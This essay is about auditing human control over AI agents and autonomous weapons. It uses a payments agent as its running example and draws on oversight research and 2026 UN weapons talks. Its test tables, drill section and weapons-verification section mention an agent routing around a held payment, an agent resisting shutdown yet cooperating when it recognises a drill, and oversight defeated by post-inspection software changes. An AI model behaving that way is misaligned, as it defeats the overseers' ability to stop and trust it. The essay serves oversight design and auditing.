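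The arithmetic covers only faults and money, but some people want control for other reasons. Under the careful plan, the agent makes or withholds 1,840 payments a day without anyone considering them. The ranking is also based on risk to the company, so it would probably leave out a €900 invoice that the agent correctly holds back under the company's rules, even though a small firm needs the money for Friday's wages. Someone who believes a person should make such decisions will not be satisfied that the agent made this one without error.

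The company can allow for this separately from fraud prevention. It could reserve 20 of the 160 checks for decisions that may seriously hurt a supplier, regardless of the risk to the company. If faults were spread evenly across the 160 checks, moving 20 of them would mean catching about 0.7 fewer faults a day. The loss would be smaller if the company gave up the least risky ones.

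## How to check that control is real

The plan for 160 careful checks assumed that the reviewer would catch 90% of the faults in the cases she checked, and the company doesn't know whether she would. An auditor will find a stop button, a written procedure and a long record of approvals, but a company whose reviewer clicks "approve" without reading could have all three. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that people be able to understand, override and stop high-risk systems, so somebody has to test whether they can.

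### What a supervisor needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a supervisor must meet four conditions to reduce risk, which in their view is the main purpose of oversight. *Causal power* means she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. *Epistemic access* means she knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what might go wrong and what each intervention would achieve. *Self-control* means she can choose any course of action open to her and follow it through. *Fitting intentions* means she wants to do the job properly.

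On their account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility plus good intentions. The reviewer with 14.4 seconds per payment lacks epistemic access, so her oversight is not effective, and she is not to blame.

At the payments company, an auditor could turn the four conditions into tests like these.

| Condition | Test | Sign of trouble |
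|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The reviewer holds 20 test payments, and the auditor asks the bank whether any of them left | The agent sends a held payment by another route |
| Epistemic access | The reviewer explains ten cases without the agent's summary | She can describe the screen but not the risk |
| Self-control | The auditor compares the first hour of a shift with the last | The checks get shorter and miss more |
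| Fitting intentions | The auditor looks at how the company pays and appraises the reviewer | She loses a bonus when payments are late |

The first test checks for what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that routinely ignores what the supervisor does. They do not count an option as false merely because it is unattractive. A working stop button is a real option even when using it would be foolish, such as stopping a production line for fun. A company that has dismissed most of its clerks would pass this test even if it could not afford to stop the agent for a day, so the auditor also needs to see what happens after someone presses the button.

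Intentions are the hardest of the four to test, because people can describe their own motives however they like. Pressures that would corrupt those intentions are easier to look for. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also prevent unfairness, but can only correct unfairness by inviting people who look less suitable. A supervisor who must file a report each time she overrides the system may stop overriding it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to stop a supervisor with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

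All four conditions can be met to varying degrees, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each is enough. A training certificate cannot prove that a reviewer knows enough, so the auditor has to watch how the reviewer uses her knowledge.

### What the whole arrangement needs

The four conditions describe one supervisor. *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development*, by Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, looks at the people and the system together. It derives four properties from the tracking and tracing conditions, using a self-driving car and hiring software as examples.

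The arrangement must first have an explicit *moral operational design domain*, and the system must stay inside it. Car engineers already specify the roads, weather and traffic that an automated car can handle. The moral version adds what the system ought to do. A hammer can injure somebody, but its proper use is on nails. The auditor would ask the payments company for the document that sets out this domain, and would fail the company if it had none. The auditor would then send the agent cases just outside the domain, such as an invoice that is really a political donation.

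People and the system also need to work from compatible assumptions about the task and each other. A driver and a car are in danger if each treats the other as in charge, however well both can drive. At the company, the auditor could ask the reviewer whose job it is to confirm a supplier's new bank details, then check what the agent does when the details change. The reviewer may believe that the agent confirms them, while the agent passes them on for her to confirm.

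The third property, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work on people and machines, is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A driver whom the car alerts at the last second has authority without ability, and so does a manager who merely signs off on the software's choice of candidates. The auditor can make three lists for each person: what they are responsible for, what they are allowed to change, and what they have managed to change in a test. Anything on the first list that is missing from either of the others is a fault.

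Finally, explicit links must connect what the system does to the people responsible. The forward link requires that anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system knows at the time that she is responsible for it. The backward link requires that an investigator can start from any outcome and readily identify the human decisions behind it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition, but they want people to be able to inspect tracing. To test the forward link, the auditor has to ask the finance director what she would answer for before anything goes wrong, because afterwards people have reason to remember it differently.

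According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but a system that has all four may still fall short. An auditor can therefore be more confident in failing a company than in passing it.

### Measuring control behind the wheel

Researchers have gone furthest with measurement in automated driving. Earlier studies judged control by analysing crashes or interviewing users. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, measured it while people drove. They put 24 people in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that pushed back. The car kept to 50 kilometres an hour and steered itself past slower traffic on a two-lane road. In each of eight automated drives, it failed to detect a motorcyclist, gave no warning,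 and would have hit him unless the driver intervened.

The drivers used two kinds of steering. In shared control, the driver and the automation both turned the wheel at the same time. In traded control, a driver who pushed hard enough took over completely, and the automation gradually resumed after she let go. From the simulator's records, George and colleagues calculated:

- how long the driver took to react when the car began to swerve;
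- how strongly the driver and the automation pushed against each other;
- the greatest force the driver used, and how often she reversed the steering;
- how smoothly the car moved;
- the shortest time to a collision with the motorcyclist;
- how often the driver took over, and how far the car departed from the automation's planned path.

After each drive, people also rated from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control, felt responsible, understood the car and felt that it understood them.

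With shared control, drivers reacted faster, used less force and stayed further from a collision. The difference in reaction time was large, at about 1.3 standard deviations. Part of it may come from how George and colleagues measured it, because they timed the start of a steering conflict in one mode and the transfer of authority in the other. They found no clear difference in the amount of steering conflict between drivers and automation.

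The drivers' ratings showed, as expected, that the more a driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her. But slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected. Perhaps people who felt in control saw no need to hurry. So an auditor could not have taken a high rating for control as a sign that the driver would react quickly.

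People seem to notice when they have no choice. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), supervisors without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one. An auditor should therefore take a reviewer seriously if she says she has no control, but should not rely on her word that she has plenty.

The drivers in the simulator study were 23 to 36 years old and came from around a single Dutch university. The researchers had warned them that the automation might cause collisions, and it failed on every automated drive, so the drivers had more reason to stay alert than a commuter does. George and colleagues offer the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as findings about drivers in general.

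*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a "cascade model" that Calvert and colleagues developed for the tracing condition, which covers more than the driver. The model breaks automated driving down into driver, vehicle and traffic environment, estimates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control, and produces a score. The score makes it easy to compare two cars, but an auditor would still want the separate estimates, because an engineer's knowledge does little to help a driver who cannot tell what the car is about to do.

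### Timing, stopping and predicting

One useful test is whether the supervisor has enough time to intervene. An auditor measures the time between the first sign of trouble and the moment when it is too late to prevent harm, and then the time the supervisor needs to notice the sign, understand it, decide, act and wait for the system to respond. If the second time is longer, the supervisor has no control over that kind of harm, however attentive she is.

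Suppose the bank holds each payment for 30 minutes before sending it. The reviewer takes two minutes to notice an alert, six to phone the supplier and one to cancel the payment, which leaves 21 minutes. But if ten alerts arrive together, each one after the first takes another seven minutes for the call and the cancellation, so she can handle at most four before the money leaves. The auditor should therefore time busy days and slow phone calls rather than average ones. Sterz and colleagues point out that extreme time pressure removes causal power as well as knowledge, because nobody can press a button that is available for only a split second.

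A drill shows whether stopping the system works in practice. Without warning, the auditor asks the reviewer to stop the agent. The auditor notes when the last payment leaves, whether any half-finished task carries on, and whether a manager rings to ask for the agent to be switched back on. She also watches the restart, since the agent may pay invoices that the clerks have already paid by hand. The company needs more than one drill, because a drill on a quiet day shows little about the last day of the month, when most invoices fall due. An agent inclined to resist being stopped might still cooperate if it recognised that it was in a drill.

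The auditor can test the reviewer's understanding by asking for predictions of what the agent will do with a set of invoices. If the agent pays 95% of the invoices it receives, a reviewer who always predicts "pay" on a typical sample will be right about 95% of the time and may understand nothing. A set of 20 invoices that the agent would hold and 20 that it would pay avoids this problem, because guessing would get only about half right. A reviewer who gets 34 of the 40 right clearly knows something about the agent. The finance director could take the same test, although she never watches the agent work.

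A reviewer may predict an agent's mistakes perfectly and still have no time to catch them, so good predictions do not show that the agent behaves well. The prediction test measures only understanding, which is one part of thick control. The auditor needs timing tests and drills to check the rest.

### Reconstructing a decision from the logs

The auditor can pick a completed payment at random and ask someone who had no part in it to reconstruct what happened. The records should show what information the agent had, which limits applied and who set them, what the reviewer saw on her screen, and how long she looked at it. This directly tests the backward link. If the reconstruction ends at "the system decided", or at an engineer who left two years ago, the company has found a fault before it hurt anyone.

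The EU's AI Act will require some of these records. According to the trade site ComplexDiscovery, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and organisations that use them must keep the logs for an appropriate period of at least six months, though the 2026 amendments postponed these duties. Six months may be too short, because a supplier might discover an underpayment only when it closes its annual accounts. By then, a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period would have deleted the evidence.

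### Catching 31 errors out of 50

Planting errors comes closest to measuring what most people want from a supervisor. Suppose the company has hired several reviewers, and over a few weeks an auditor slips 50 faulty payments into their work, with the bank's agreement that no money will leave. The reviewers catch 31 of the 50, or 62%.

Another 50 errors would probably give a somewhat different figure. The standard error is the square root of 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 50, about 7 percentage points, and the usual margin of error is roughly twice that. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 48% to 74%. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

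The result shows that the reviewers are not simply approving everything, since they would then have caught no errors. It also rules out the 90% catch rate the company hoped for. It does not show that they catch more than half, because the interval starts at 48%. If the company had promised its insurer a catch rate of at least 50%, the auditor could not yet say whether it had kept the promise. Testing the reviewers on more errors would narrow the interval, but slowly. If they caught 124 out of 200, which is also 62%, the interval would be about 55% to 68%.

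A single rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 40 of the planted errors were duplicate invoices, of which the reviewers caught 30, and ten were changed bank details, of which they caught one. The total is still 31 out of 50, but a fraudster who changes bank details will nearly always succeed. The rate could also hide one careless reviewer. If she handled 15 of the errors and missed 14, the problem is mostly with her, and her colleagues did well. The interval would then be misleading too, because the calculation treats the 50 results as independent.

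The auditor must also count false alarms, because reviewers who held every payment would catch all 50 errors but block every legitimate payment too. She also has to decide where to plant the errors. Errors planted in the agent's finished work test only the reviewers, while forged invoices sent to the agent test the agent and the reviewers together. The company may do better on the forged invoices because the agent will stop some of them. Suppose the agent stops 40 of 50 and the reviewers catch five of the ten that get through. Together they have stopped 90%, although the reviewers caught only half of the forgeries that reached them.

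Even if reviewers catch every error the auditor planted, the test covers only those kinds of error and leaves some purposes of control untested. For example, the same reviewers may have no idea why the agent is holding a small firm's money, and so be unable to explain it to the firm.

### Traceable, predictable and explainable

Diplomats argued about several of these tests at the weapons talks in September 2026, though mostly as a dispute over words. The draft asked that people be able to predict, trace and explain what an autonomous weapon does, and some delegations objected that nobody had defined the terms. On 3 September a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions, which appear in the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026):

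- *Traceability* is "recording, retaining, and reconstructing inputs, outputs, and behaviors" of the weapons.
- *Predictability* is "reliably anticipating outputs, behavior, and performance" under foreseeable conditions of use.
- *Explainability* is understanding inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under the same conditions.

The representative also defined reliability as the probability that the weapons and their anticipated effects are correct, and said that AI and robotics specialists and regulators already use all four terms.

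These definitions are clear enough to suggest tests, though none sets a threshold for passing them. An auditor could check traceability by reconstructing an attack from the logs, and predictability by comparing an officer's forecasts with what the weapon does in trials. Explainability is vaguer, since its definition does not specify who must understand the weapon or how well.

The day before, Russia had said it did not know what the terms meant or how states would apply them, but was ready to work on definitions, according to that morning's United Nations transcript. The United Arab Emirates noted that the terms had no agreed technical or legal definition and did not want them to become absolute requirements. American diplomats objected that the law of war contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon, and wanted any such measure to serve existing rules on attacks.

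Britain raised a subtler problem that afternoon, according to another United Nations transcript. It said that "traceable" sounds like a way to find the accountable decision-maker, but that engineers generally use the word for reconstructing a system's data and the logic behind its outputs. Nottingham's definition uses the engineers' sense. A weapon could therefore have perfect logs and still fail the philosophers' tracing condition, because no officer understood it or knew that she would have to answer for it. Britain's answer was to refer only to explainability, but it would be better to ask separately for logs and for an officer who understands the weapon and knows she is accountable for it.

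Turkey objected that the terms were too strict. Its diplomats said that absolute predictability is an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and that a text without a qualifier could be read as requiring a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system. They wanted a word such as "adequately" before "predictable". Pakistan replied that it did not want absolute predictability either, but that people cannot judge an attack by its anticipated effects unless they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour. Switzerland asked how an army could estimate harm to civilians without predicting that behaviour.

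The two sides were closer than they sounded. A test could require a weapon to behave as its operators forecast in, for example, 97 of 100 trials under stated conditions, which is demanding but far from absolute. If the weapon kept learning afterwards, the army would have to freeze its software or repeat the trials. The word "adequately" would have made the standard achievable, but someone would still have had to choose the required success rate. States instead dropped the terms from the final report. The head of the South Korean peace group 피스모모 told 한겨레21 that this weakened the basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident.

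### What an auditor cannot see

An auditor can test whether an agent follows human reasons by changing one fact at a time. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury should move with the temperature and not with the humidity. In the same way, the agent should react when a supplier's bank details change but not when the invoice uses a different typeface. Passing shows that the agent tracks the right things in the cases the auditor tried, but no set of tests can show that it will follow human reasons in situations that nobody has tried.

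Even for ordinary cases, a clean record proves less than people tend to think. If the agent got one payment in 1,000 wrong, it would still have about a 5% chance of making 3,000 correct payments in a row. So after 3,000 faultless tests, the auditor can be fairly sure only that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 payments. At 2,000 payments a day, that could still mean almost two failures daily. The calculation also assumes that future invoices will resemble the ones she tested.

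For weapons, the most informative tests are hard to arrange. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the September text to call for realistic simulations, and Utrecht University proposed testing in environments representative of where the weapon would be used (United Nations transcript, 2 September). The chair said earlier changes had limited the wording to simulations to keep battlefields from becoming testing grounds. That is a good reason, but simulations test only the unexpected events that their designers thought to include.

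It is also difficult to tell whether a reviewer really considered a decision. Logs can show that she did not, for example if she closed a 40-page file after three seconds. But if the file stayed open for 20 minutes, she still may not have read it. A written reason is better evidence, until reviewers start to copy the same reason into every file. An auditor could also ask her about a few decisions the same day, including what would have changed her mind. Together with planted errors, this can show that she generally thinks about her work, but not that she thought about one particular family's claim. The requirement that a person judge each grave decision is therefore the hardest for an auditor to confirm. A spending limit is much easier to check, because the auditor can try to exceed it.

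A rival state's weapon is even harder to check, because that state controls what outsiders see. A drone that waits for an officer's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner could switch it from one to the other with a software update after inspectors leave. Logs would help only if the state handed them over unaltered. Utrecht University suggested that states keep operational logs to review how their weapons had functioned, but each state would be reviewing its own conduct. Russia objected even to a duty to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating violations, calling it an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs (United Nations transcript, 2 September).

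Voluntary openness can build some confidence. Britain saw particular value in states sharing how they carry out legal reviews of new weapons, and the United Arab Emirates supported this as long as it remained voluntary and protected national security. Outsiders can verify physical limits more easily than promises about judgement. An inspector can measure a drone's fuel tank and count its munitions to work out how far it can fly and roughly how many times it can strike, whatever software it runs.
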